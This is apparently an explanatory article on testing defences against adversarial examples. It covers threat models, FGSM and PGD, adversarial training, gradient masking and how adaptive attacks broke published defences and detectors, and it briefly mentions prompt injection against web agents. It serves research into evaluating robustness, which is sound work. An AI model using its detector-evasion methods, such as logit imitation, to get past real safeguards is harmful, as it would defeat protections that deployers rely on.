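# Evaluating adversarial defences against adaptive attackers, especially black-box attacks that use output scores

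## Adversarial examples, defences and what an attacker can see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. For example, changing a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice can make a classifier that had correctly answered "cat" answer "dog". The US standards agency, NIST (2025), dates early attacks of this kind to 1988, and attacks on spam filters to 2004. The research field grew after 2013, when two groups independently showed how to find such inputs using a model's gradients, which measure how its output changes with each pixel.

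A defence is a change to the model, its training or the system around it that is meant to stop adversarial examples from working. NIST notes that researchers have published many defences with tests against fairly weak attackers, and that stronger attacks then broke them. Judging such a test requires a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, and how much the attacker can change the input. The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) points out that a model that resists untargeted attacks also resists targeted ones, so defence papers mostly test the untargeted kind.

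### The perturbation budget

Take an image x as a list of d numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (full intensity). The attacker submits a changed image x′. The ℓ∞ distance between the two is the largest change to any single number:

‖x′ − x‖∞ = max over i of |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

The perturbation budget ε caps this distance. With ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, a pixel at 0.500 may end up anywhere from 0.469 to 0.531, and a pixel at 0.99 may rise only to 1, since x′ must still be an image. The budget does not limit how many pixels change, so all of them may. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) also presents attacks under two other distances: ℓ0, which counts altered pixels, and ℓ2, the ordinary Euclidean distance.

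*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, to explain why such small changes are enough. If an attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the n weights have average size m, the output moves by ε·m·n. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has n = 3,072 numbers. With m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the output moves by about 0.96, although each number changes by only about 0.031. Random noise of the same size moves the output far less, because its effects on the output mostly cancel out.

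The perturbation budget ε has to be small enough that the correct label stays the same. Once ε passes 0.5, the attacker can turn any image into uniform grey, which no classifier could be expected to label correctly.

### Logits, probabilities and the margin

A classifier computes one raw number per class, the logit z, and answers with the class whose logit is largest. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

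pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Either set of numbers counts as the model's scores. The margin loss is the score of the true class minus the highest other score. The classifier is right when this loss is positive and wrong when it is negative. Training more often uses the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the true class. This loss grows as p falls. The example below shows an invented three-class classifier's output for a picture of a cat, first untouched and then under two perturbations.

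| Image | Logits (cat, dog, fox) | Probabilities | Logit margin | Cross-entropy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0, 1.0, 0.0 | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | 2.0 | 0.170 | cat |
| First change | 2.4, 1.6, 0.1 | 0.645, 0.290, 0.065 | 0.8 | 0.438 | cat |
| Second change | 1.5, 2.0, 0.0 | 0.348, 0.574, 0.078 | −0.5 | 1.055 | dog |

An attacker who sees only the probabilities can still recover the logit margin, because softmax discards only a constant added to all the logits. For example, log(0.844/0.114) gives the margin of 2.0.

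An attacker tries to raise the cross-entropy or lower the margin. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, reverse the margin's sign so that both losses are maximised. The two losses can behave quite differently. Multiplying the logits in the first row by ten changes none of the classifier's answers, but the probability of "cat" becomes 0.999999998 and the cross-entropy is almost flat. On one published model, Croce and Hein found that the computed gradient of the cross-entropy was zero for nearly every pixel, and that dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack far more effective. This is one form of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients do not lead to them.

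### Two attacks that follow the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step. Write L(θ, x, y) for the loss of a model with parameters θ on image x with true class y. Then

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss. FGSM moves every pixel in that direction by the whole budget, regardless of how steep the rise is (values that leave the range from 0 to 1 are set to the nearest limit). For a linear two-class model, this is the worst perturbation the budget allows. For a deep network, FGSM treats a curved loss surface as flat, but it still works surprisingly well on undefended models. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples at ε = 0.25. Carlini and Wagner stress that FGSM was designed to be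 fast rather than optimal.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and looks at the gradient afresh before each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel outside the budget back to the budget's edge. For example, if a pixel started at 0.500 and is now at 0.528, a step of 0.008 would take it to 0.536, and the projection would return it to 0.531. The attack normally starts from a random point inside the budget, and the attacker may repeat it from several others and keep any result that succeeds.

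Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) established PGD's reputation in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For each of a handful of images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar loss values, which led them to conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. The evidence is decent for the networks they studied, but it may not apply to a network whose defence changes the shape of the loss.

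### Adversarial training

The most durable defence so far is to train on adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues state the aim as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the perturbation δ that increases the loss most on a given image, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing parameters that keep this worst-case loss small on average. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the trainer approximates it by running an attack on each batch of images, then updates the parameters using the perturbed images and their correct labels. What the model learns therefore depends on which attack the trainer uses.

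Goodfellow and colleagues trained with FGSM, giving equal weight to clean and perturbed images, and the error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The test used the same attack as the training, so this drop doesn't establish robustness to other attacks. The loss on FGSM examples can be low because no harmful perturbation exists nearby, or because the loss surface has become so curved around each image that one straight step no longer finds the perturbations that do exist. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that single-step training can lead to the second outcome. Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, computes some of the training examples on other, fixed models. Mądry and colleagues had likewise found that networks trained on FGSM with a large perturbation budget had no robustness to PGD.

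Training on an iterative attack such as PGD prevents much of this escape, because the attack recomputes the gradient at each step. Seven PGD steps add seven gradient computations to every batch. PGD training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the large network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% with normal training and 87.3% with PGD training.

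### What the attacker can see

Both FGSM and PGD need the gradient, and the gradient needs the parameters. An attacker without them has to work differently, and how differently depends on what the target gives back. Tramèr and colleagues, in the 2017 paper, define the possibilities formally by writing out where a model comes from:

h ← train(𝓗, X, Y, r)

The training procedure takes an architecture 𝓗, training images X with labels Y, and some randomness r (such as the initial parameter values), and produces the model h.

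A white-box attacker has all of it, including the finished parameters, and can run any attack.

A non-interactive black-box attacker knows the training procedure and the architecture and can draw fresh images from the same source as the training data, but does not know r or the parameters and cannot query the target. The attacker must therefore rely on a transfer attack, which means training their own model, the surrogate, using full access to it to compute adversarial examples, and sending these to the target in the hope that they fool it too. *SoK* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, gives the example of a malware author who cannot test files against the victim's detector beforehand.

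An interactive black-box attacker has the same knowledge and can also query the target, choosing each query based on earlier replies. In the formal definition, the target returns only the predicted label, y = arg max h(x). A later remark adds that if the target also returns the scores h(x), the attacker could use queries to estimate the gradient and then apply the white-box methods. The paper's experiments include neither kind of query, so its good results cover only transferred examples, not attackers who can read scores.

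In practice, scores give an attacker much more information than labels do. In the table of cats, the answer is still "cat" after the first change, so a label-only attacker has learned almost nothing, while a score-based attacker sees the margin drop from 2.0 to 0.8 and knows to continue in that direction. Real services often return scores for only the few most likely classes. Suya and colleagues found only one published attack built for that case. They made a better one, but when they restricted it to the top score, a label-only attack mostly beat it. Label-only attacks are therefore worth trying even on a model that returns scores. In principle, extra information can't hurt an attacker, who is free to ignore it, but existing attacks that use more information are not always stronger.

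Papers that report black-box robustness can also mean different things by "black-box". In the 2017 definitions, every attacker knows how the target was trained, including any defence. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) insist on this assumption even for black-box threat models, following the cryptographic rule that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. NIST, by contrast, reserves "black-box" for attackers with little or no knowledge of the system, and calls an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters "grey-box".

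### Why robust accuracy is only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack. The last four words matter. These are results that Mądry and colleagues reported for a single CIFAR-10 network, always with ε = 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
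| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD on the margin loss, 30 steps | 46.8% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The network is the same in every row. If its makers had stopped at FGSM, they could have reported 56.1%, which would have been ten points too high. The evaluation aims to measure accuracy under the best possible attack within the budget. Every row gives an upper bound on that accuracy, and the lowest row is the most informative. Running several attacks and counting an image as robust only if all of them fail on it gives a tighter bound.

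A model is robust at an image if every permitted change leaves its answer correct, so one counterexample is enough to disprove robustness. Failed attempts rule out only the images that were tried. For a 32-by-32 colour image whose values may each move by up to 8 levels out of 255, there can be 17 to the power 3,072 permitted images, a number with 3,780 digits. Random sampling can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of showing the failure.

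A mathematical proof can supply the missing lower bound on accuracy. Such proofs exist, though mostly for networks designed to allow them and for small budgets, and they cover particular images, not new ones. For most defences the evidence is a record of failed attacks, and its worth depends on how hard the attackers tried. Croce and Hein applied a standard set of stronger attacks to more than 50 published models, without tuning them to the individual defences. They measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. An adaptive attack, designed after the defence is fixed and with knowledge of how it works, can reduce accuracy further.

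An attack refutes a robustness claim only if it stays within the limits stated in that claim. The 2017 ensemble training paper describes rotating MNIST digits by 20 degrees and then running an iterative version of FGSM, which cut the accuracy of the PGD-trained MNIST network to 65%. This result matters to anyone who wants to deploy the network, but it does not refute the claim of robustness within an ℓ∞ budget, because a rotation changes many pixel values by much more than the budget allows.

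## What makes an attack adaptive

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, set three conditions for an adaptive attack. The attacker must build it after the defence is completely specified, use knowledge of how the defence works, and face no limits except those in the threat model.

Because of the condition on timing, an attack can stop being adaptive if the defenders change their method in response to it. Someone then has to design another attack for the new version. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to the test data in machine learning, which researchers keep back until they have finished adjusting a model. Defenders who keep adjusting after the last attack may end up with a defence that stops only that attack.

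The condition on limits rules out handicapping the attacker, for example with a cap of a few thousand iterations. A defence that takes ten seconds per image to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. One defence randomly resizes and pads each image, and its designers had dismissed an attack covering many of the random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. If the defender can enforce a cap on queries, however, that cap belongs in the threat model.

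### Strong attacks, white-box attacks and reused attacks

An attack can be strong without being adaptive. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) presented a detector, a defence that flags suspicious inputs, and tested it against PGD attacks of 10 to 1,000 steps. The detection rate barely changed as the number of steps increased, because the attacks were designed only to make the classifier wrong and took no account of the detector.

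Those runs had full access to the classifier's gradients, but an attacker with much less access can still be adaptive. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) studies attackers who plant misleading pop-ups on websites that AI agents browse. The non-adaptive attacker does not know the defence and uses a fixed pop-up and landing page. The adaptive attacker never sees any parameters, but may query the defended agent for up to 10 rounds, study its responses and rework the attack separately for each defence.

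Reused attacks are harder to recognise as non-adaptive. According to a 2020 paper on adaptive attacks by Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences tested adaptively rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But researchers commonly took an attack that had broken an earlier defence and ran it on the new one without considering what had to change. Although such an attack was adapted to the earlier defence, it is a fixed attack against the new one.

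*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) presents a defence called GCD, which biases the information that an attacker can extract from a model's scores. Its adaptive evaluation still consists of two existing attacks. One averages many outputs to cancel random noise, but as the paper points out, averaging does not remove a deterministic bias like GCD's, so that attack's failure is little evidence of robustness. The other estimates and exploits patterns in a defence's behaviour, which seems better suited, but neither attack was designed around GCD. *ATAC* (2025), which presents a defence for the image-and-text model CLIP, instead introduces two new attacks designed with full access to the defence's components. One of them deliberately triggers the defence's correction step while searching for perturbations that still produce a wrong answer afterwards.

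A new attack written for a particular defence can also be too weak to test it properly. Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, was tested with an attack designed for it. The adversarially trained version kept 80% accuracy under that attack, but 30% under one that Athalye and colleagues devised later.

Tramèr and colleagues offer an informal rule that, for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. Surviving a list of known attacks is therefore only a sanity check, even if all of them were once adaptive. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which concerns instructions hidden in material that a language model reads, notes that many academic tests of defences still rely on non-adaptive attacks.

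### Adversarial risk and obscurity

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, give a name to the gap between what a test measures and what it is meant to measure. Let N(x) be the set of images that the perturbation budget permits around x, and let ℓ(x′, y) be 1 if the model misclassifies x′ and 0 if it does not. The adversarial risk R is the average loss when every image receives its worst permitted perturbation:

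R = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over x′ in N(x) of ℓ(x′, y) ]

Nobody can search all of N(x). An evaluator instead chooses an attack a, which returns a single image a(x, y) from N(x), and measures the surrogate risk:

R̂(a) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ ℓ(a(x, y), y) ]

The model's obscurity to the attack is the difference:

Obscurity(a) = R − R̂(a)

Obscurity is high when many adversarial examples exist and the attack fails to find them.

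Any attack gives a lower bound on the true risk, and the proof is short. The image a(x, y) is one of the permitted images, so its loss cannot exceed the largest loss among them:

ℓ(a(x, y), y) ≤ max over x′ in N(x) of ℓ(x′, y)

This holds for every image, so it also holds for the average, and R̂(a) ≤ R. Accuracy is 1 minus risk, so this lower bound on risk gives the upper bound on robust accuracy described earlier. The bound holds for any attack that stays within the budget. Even an attack that leaves every image unchanged gives a lower bound on risk, equal to the ordinary error rate.

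Suppose that 90 of 100 test images have an adversarial example within the budget, and that one attack finds 30 of them and another finds 70. The evaluator measures 70% accuracy with the first attack and 30% with the second, while the true figure is 10%. The model's obscurity to the first attack is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. An evaluator who has only the two results can't calculate this value, but can tell that it is at least 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. In general, a second attack b gives the lower bound Obscurity(a) ≥ R̂(b) − R̂(a).

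Testing on more images does not close this gap. In ordinary testing, the average loss on held-out images is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, and it becomes more precise with more images. The surrogate risk is biased downwards, and a larger sample makes it more precise without reducing the bias.

Neither the true risk nor the obscurity can normally be computed, but Uesato and colleagues argue that obscurity is much easier to reason about in advance. The evaluator asks whether the attack would find adversarial examples if they existed, rather than whether the model has any. For PGD runs that ignore a detector, the answer is plainly no, and the evaluator can see this before running them. The same reasoning correctly predicted which defences in their experiments would fail.

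*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses "adaptive" in a related but different sense. It defines vulnerability to an optimal adaptive attack as the average result when the attacker picks the best available attack for each input, and contrasts this with the single fixed attack that does best on average. If one attack succeeds on half of the inputs and another succeeds on the other half, the best fixed attack succeeds on 50% and the adaptive attacker on 100%. This definition allows the attacker to use information about the model, but it does not require the attack to come after the defence.

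### From a first reading to a working attack

Tramèr and colleagues broke or substantially weakened all thirteen defences they examined, each of which had been accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS. They say almost all of these defences had already been tested with adaptive attacks, although their case notes record no such test for three. They chose the defences to cover different ideas rather than at random, but they published results for every defence they chose. The creators of twelve of the defences confirmed the results. The attacks needed no new techniques, which suggests that the original evaluations failed because of how the evaluators chose and combined existing tools.

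The attacker first studies the paper and source code for reasons the defence might still be vulnerable even though its original test did not show it. The attacker then turns the most promising reason into a hypothesis, chooses a loss that expresses what a successful attack must achieve and an optimiser to maximise it, and runs the attack. If the attack fails, the attacker uses the result to form the next hypothesis and repeats the process.

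The defence Mixup Inference, for example, blends the input image with other images in a 60:40 ratio and averages the classifier's logits over 15 such blends. Its designers reported 63.4% accuracy against an attacker who ignored the defence and roughly 57% against an adaptive one. Tramèr and colleagues were suspicious that the figures were so close, since knowing the defence should normally help an attacker a great deal. They found the explanation in the source code, where the adaptive attack ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations. Averaging the results of several ineffective attacks is unlikely to produce an effective one.

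They hypothesised that the attack should include the blending in every gradient computation. They ran 50 steps of PGD through the complete defence, blending in freshly chosen images at each step. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, against 42.5% for the same classifier without blending. The blending had therefore added almost no robustness beyond what the classifier already had from adversarial training.

### Six recurring themes

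The main rule in the 2020 paper is to keep the attack simple. Tramèr and colleagues start as close as they can to plain gradient steps on a suitable loss and add something only when that fails, because a simple attack is easier to diagnose. The original evaluation of one detector used a sum of four loss terms, several of them hard to optimise together. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a confident adversarial example and searched along the straight line between it and the original image for a point that passed both of the detector's checks. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector caught none of the attacks.

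They draw six more specific themes from the thirteen cases.

1. Attack the full defence. One method compresses and restores an image before classifying it, and its designers had tested it with adversarial examples computed on the bare classifier. When Tramèr and colleagues included the compression in the attack, they needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as the 15 needed for an undefended model.
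2. Find the parts that matter. A defence built from three networks calculated each class's score from four terms, but only one term varied much between classes. Attacking that term alone pushed accuracy below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.
3. Choose an objective that makes the problem easier. An attacker can target each wrong class in turn and keep any success, or imitate the model's internal response to a real image of another class. One classifier picked the class whose fixed "centre" lay nearest to the image's features. Moving the features directly towards each wrong centre cut its accuracy from 24% to under 0.5%.
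4. Use a consistent loss, meaning one for which a higher value always makes for a stronger attack.
5. Try different optimisers and settings. Sometimes an attack that uses only scores or labels does better than one that follows gradients.
6. Use a strong adaptive attack in adversarial training too. ME-Net discards random pixels and reconstructs the image, and its designers combined it with adversarial training. The combination kept 32% accuracy under a better attack, while adversarial training alone gives over 40% on the same architecture. The likely reason is that the attack used in training was too weak to find the worst perturbations.

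### A loss that a perfect optimiser could maximise in vain

The need for consistency is easiest to see in another of the thirteen defences, which trains a separate detector for each class. Each detector h gives the image a score, and the system answers with the highest-scoring class, or rejects the image if even the highest score is below a threshold. The original adaptive attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes:

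L(x′, y) = max over i ≠ y of hᵢ(x′)

This looks reasonable, because the attacker does want a wrong class to score highly. But the loss leaves out the score of the true class. Suppose that the budget permits just two changes to a picture of a cat, with these invented scores and a rejection threshold of 3:

| Image | Cat | Dog | Fox | Highest wrong score | Highest wrong score minus cat | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
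| Original | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −3 | cat |
| First change | 9 | 6 | 5 | 6 | −3 | cat |
| Second change | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | dog |

A perfect optimiser would choose the first change, because its loss is 6 and the second change's is only 4. But the first change raises all three scores by four, so the answer is still "cat", while the second change is a successful attack. More steps, more restarts or a better gradient would only make the search find the failed attack more reliably. Subtracting the true class's score from the loss corrects the ranking. The second change then has the higher loss, and a positive loss always means a wrong answer.

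The attack Tramèr and colleagues used in practice is also designed to get past the rejection threshold. For each wrong class in turn, it raises that class's score above all the others, then raises it further so that the system accepts the image. With the threshold set to reject 5% of ordinary images, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

An inconsistent loss has its maximum in the wrong place, whereas a model with gradient masking may have a good loss whose maximum is hard to reach. Even cross-entropy is not fully consistent, since its value can be higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. If a classifier gives a cat picture probabilities of 0.40 for "cat" and 0.30 for each of two other classes, its answer is right and the loss is 0.92. If it gives 0.45 for "cat" and 0.55 for "dog", its answer is wrong but the loss is only 0.80. For a plain classifier, using the negative of the margin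 as the loss avoids this.

An inconsistent loss can still work, though. Tramèr and colleagues tested a defence in which three networks vote. They attacked the average of the networks' probabilities, although they knew that a wrong answer needs only two of the three votes. This cut accuracy to 1.5%, so they didn't look for a better loss.

### "The Odds are Odd": changing the objective

The detector of Roth and colleagues relies on a weakness of common attacks. If one adds random noise to an ordinary picture of a dog, the classifier's preference for "dog" stays about the same. If an attack has turned a cat picture into a "dog", noise tends to move the logits back towards "cat". The detector measures this movement. Let y be the class the model predicts, i any other class, and mᵢ(x) = z_y(x) − zᵢ(x) the predicted class's lead in logits. The detector computes how much this lead shrinks, on average,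 under noise δ:

Dᵢ(x) = mᵢ(x) − E_δ[ mᵢ(x + δ) ]

It flags the image if Dᵢ exceeds a threshold for any class i. (The full version also rescales Dᵢ for each pair of classes.)

On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the detector flagged 99.1% of PGD examples and only 0.2% of clean images. Roth and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew about the defence. At each step of PGD, this attacker averaged the loss over 100 noisy copies of the image so that the perturbation would survive noise, a method Carlini and Wagner had used in 2017 against an earlier randomised detector. Detection fell to 71.4%, with false alarms at 4.5%. Computing gradients through the statistical test itself worked less well for the attacker. Roth and colleagues concluded that even an attacker aware of the defence could not evade it.

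Tramèr and colleagues looked separately at the two parts of Dᵢ, the lead without noise and the lead with it. Invented numbers show why each of the usual attacks gets caught when the threshold is 2:

| Image that the model calls "dog" | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog picture | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Cat, standard PGD | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Cat, smallest successful perturbation | 0.5 | −4 | 4.5 |
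| Cat, PGD averaged over noise | 35 | 28 | 7 |
| Cat, logits matched to a dog picture | 8 | 6.5 | 1.5 |

Standard PGD keeps widening the gap between the logits for as long as it runs, so the gap becomes abnormally large. An attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation stops just across the boundary between two classes, where a little noise pushes the image back. Averaging over noise makes the perturbation more resistant to noise but doesn't stop the gap without noise from growing too large. To escape detection, an adversarial example needs both a normal logit gap and normal resistance to noise.

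Their attack therefore stopped trying to maximise an error. It took an untouched image x_t from another class and tried to reproduce its logits, minimising

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

This always fooled the classifier, and the detector flagged only 17% of the results. A version of the detector that used ten sources of noise and needed more computation flagged 10%. Tramèr and colleagues then added averaging over noise to the new objective, and detection fell to 0%, below the rate of false alarms on ordinary images. Roth and colleagues had used the same averaging technique, but with the wrong objective.

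Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, independently reached the same result with an attack that imitates the average logits of a class instead of those of one image. They set the detector to give 1% false alarms and compared the methods at several noise levels. At one level, averaging over noise with the usual objective cut detection from 96.6% to 3.6%, but at two higher levels it left detection at 58.4% and 77.6%. Imitating logits cut detection to 0.3% or less at every level.

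They then tried to strengthen the defence, as its defenders might. They replaced the statistical test with a small neural network trained to distinguish adversarial logits from ordinary ones, and retrained it on examples from the attack that had just beaten it. For the last version, they repeated this cycle of attack and retraining 25 times. The table shows the share of adversarial examples that each version detected at a 5% false-alarm rate.

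| Detector trained on | Caught, older attack | Caught, attack designed for this detector |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | 100% | 1.6% |
| Logit imitation | 62.7% | 1.7% |
| 25 rounds of new attacks | 83.1% | 2.9% |

Logit imitation is the newly designed attack in the first row and the older attack in the other two, where the new attack adds a term for fooling the detector itself. Someone who reused logit imitation on the last detector and called it adaptive would have reported a detection rate of 83.1%.

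Hosseini and colleagues conclude that statistics of logits cannot be used to detect adversarial examples, but their evidence comes from one network architecture on CIFAR-10, which is limited support for such a general claim. Tramèr and colleagues note that the logits of an adversarially trained network are hard to match to those of another class, so the detector might work better with such a network.

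### Ensemble diversity: changing the optimiser

An ensemble combines several networks into one classifier. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained three networks together and averaged their probabilities. They wanted the networks to disagree about which wrong answer is most likely, so that a perturbation that fools one would be less likely to fool the others.

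For each training image, they take each network's probabilities for the wrong classes and rescale them into a vector of length 1. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix M, the diversity is

det(MᵀM)

For two networks whose vectors form an angle φ, this diversity equals sin²φ, which is 0 if they spread probability over the wrong classes in the same proportions and 1 if they put it on entirely different wrong classes. Training rewards the logarithm of the diversity and the entropy of the averaged prediction, which keeps some probability on the wrong classes. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.01, the ensemble had 48.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 23.4% for three networks trained in the usual way.

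Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in this design that should stop gradients from working, so they saw no need for a special loss. They suspected that the problem lay in the attacks' settings. Pang and colleagues had run seven kinds of attack, but three were closely related to PGD. One of these, BIM, differs from PGD only in starting at the original image instead of a random point. Random starts usually help, yet BIM did slightly better than PGD (46.6%).

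The step size is a likely explanation. These attacks took ten steps of ε/10 each, so a pixel could move at most ε in total. That was just enough to reach the edge of the budget from the pixel's original value, but a pixel that started at a random point on one side of that value could not reach the edge on the other side.

Another warning sign that Tramèr and colleagues cite is weaker than it looks, because it compares figures from two different attacks. They found it implausible that the ensemble should beat adversarial training by 30.4% (under PGD) to 27.8% (under BIM) at ε = 0.02. The ensemble did lead under BIM, by 31.0% to 27.8%, but adversarial training led under PGD, by 32.8% to 30.4%.

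The hypothesis about the settings turned out to be right. These are the results as Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack step by step:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD as originally reported, 10 steps | 48.4% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| Brendel and Bethge attack added | 5% |
| That attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

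Running PGD for more than 250 steps made no further difference. The Brendel and Bethge attack searches in the opposite direction. It starts from a heavily perturbed image that the model already misclassifies and moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original, so it could succeed on images where PGD, working outwards from near the original, got stuck.

The final attack contains nothing specific to diversity, but it is still adaptive because Tramèr and colleagues chose it after studying the defence and finding that the problem lay in the optimiser rather than the loss. The result also gives an exact figure for obscurity, which is rare. Accuracy fell to zero, so every image that had survived the original PGD test had an adversarial example within the budget. The adversarial risk on the test images is therefore 1, and the ensemble's obscurity to the original test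 was 0.484.

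## How a defence can mislead gradient attacks

The diverse ensemble had usable gradients, and breaking it mostly required running the gradient attack for more steps. Many other defences lack usable gradients because the gradient points in a useless direction, changes at random or does not exist. This gradient masking can come from a defence's design or develop by accident during training.

### How training can weaken its own attack

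With FGSM, adversarial training minimises the loss on the examples that FGSM produces, which can be much lower than the worst-case loss:

min over h of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ L(h(x_FGSM), y) ], where x_FGSM = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(h(x), y))

The model h appears twice. It classifies the perturbed image, and its gradient also determines what that image is. In the 2017 paper on ensemble adversarial training, Tramèr and colleagues point out that a sufficiently flexible model can therefore bring this loss close to zero in two very different ways. One is to be robust:

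L(h(x_FGSM), y) ≈ max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of L(h(x′), y) ≈ 0

The other is to have a gradient that sends FGSM to the wrong place:

L(h(x_FGSM), y) ≪ max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of L(h(x′), y)

The training loss is equally low in both cases, so the objective does not favour the robust model. Tramèr and colleagues call the second solution a degenerate minimum and compare it to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective through behaviour its designer did not intend.

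An invented example with a single pixel shows how little has to change. The attacker may move the pixel by up to 1 unit in either direction, and training has left this loss around the original value:

| Change to the pixel | −1 | −0.5 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

At a perturbation of 0, the loss rises slightly to the right, so FGSM moves all the way to the right end, where the loss is 0.05, lower than at the start. The worst perturbation is at the left end. An attack that takes many tiny steps also moves right and gets stuck on the small peak near a perturbation of 0.05.

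### The evidence on Inception v3

Tramèr and colleagues looked for this effect in an Inception v3 network that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had adversarially trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The training attack was Step-LL, a variant of FGSM that moves the image towards y_LL, the class that the model considers least likely:

x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(h(x), y_LL))

They first measured how much of the possible damage one step achieves by dividing the loss after Step-LL by the highest loss that an iterative attack could find, using 1,000 test images. The average ratio was 19% for an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% for the adversarially trained one. (The paper's phrase "within 19% of the optimum loss" sounds like a gap of 19%, but then the drop to 7% would mean that the attack had improved.) The iterative attack may have missed the true maximum, so the real ratios could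 be lower.

The average size of the gradient was larger in the adversarially trained network, at 0.17 against 0.10, so a flatter loss surface does not explain the result. The gradient's direction had changed. The cosine similarity between the single-step and multi-step perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

The error rates below are for ε = 16/256. Those under attack come from 10,000 test images.

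| Attack | Error, ordinary network | Error, adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Step-LL, white-box | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Step-LL, transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two gradient steps, white-box | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Random step, then Step-LL, white-box | 80.0% | 64.8% |

White-box Step-LL gives the adversarially trained network an error rate of 26.6%, just 4.6 points above the rate on clean images. Examples computed on a different network raise the error rate to 36.3%, although that attacker knows less about the network under attack. Testing only with white-box Step-LL would therefore wrongly suggest that adversarial training had almost solved the problem. By the inequality from the previous section, the network's obscurity to white-box Step-LL is at least 0.363 − 0.266 = 0.097.

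The perturbations were also weak against other networks. Examples computed on the adversarially trained network gave the ordinary Inception v3 an error of 36.4%, compared with 43.8% for those computed on Inception v4. So training had made the attack produce weaker perturbations, as well as making the network more resistant to one kind of perturbation.

### One random step

If the misleading curvature is confined to a small region around each image, an attacker can leave that region before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues do this with an attack called R+FGSM:

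x′ = x + α · sign(𝒩(0, I))

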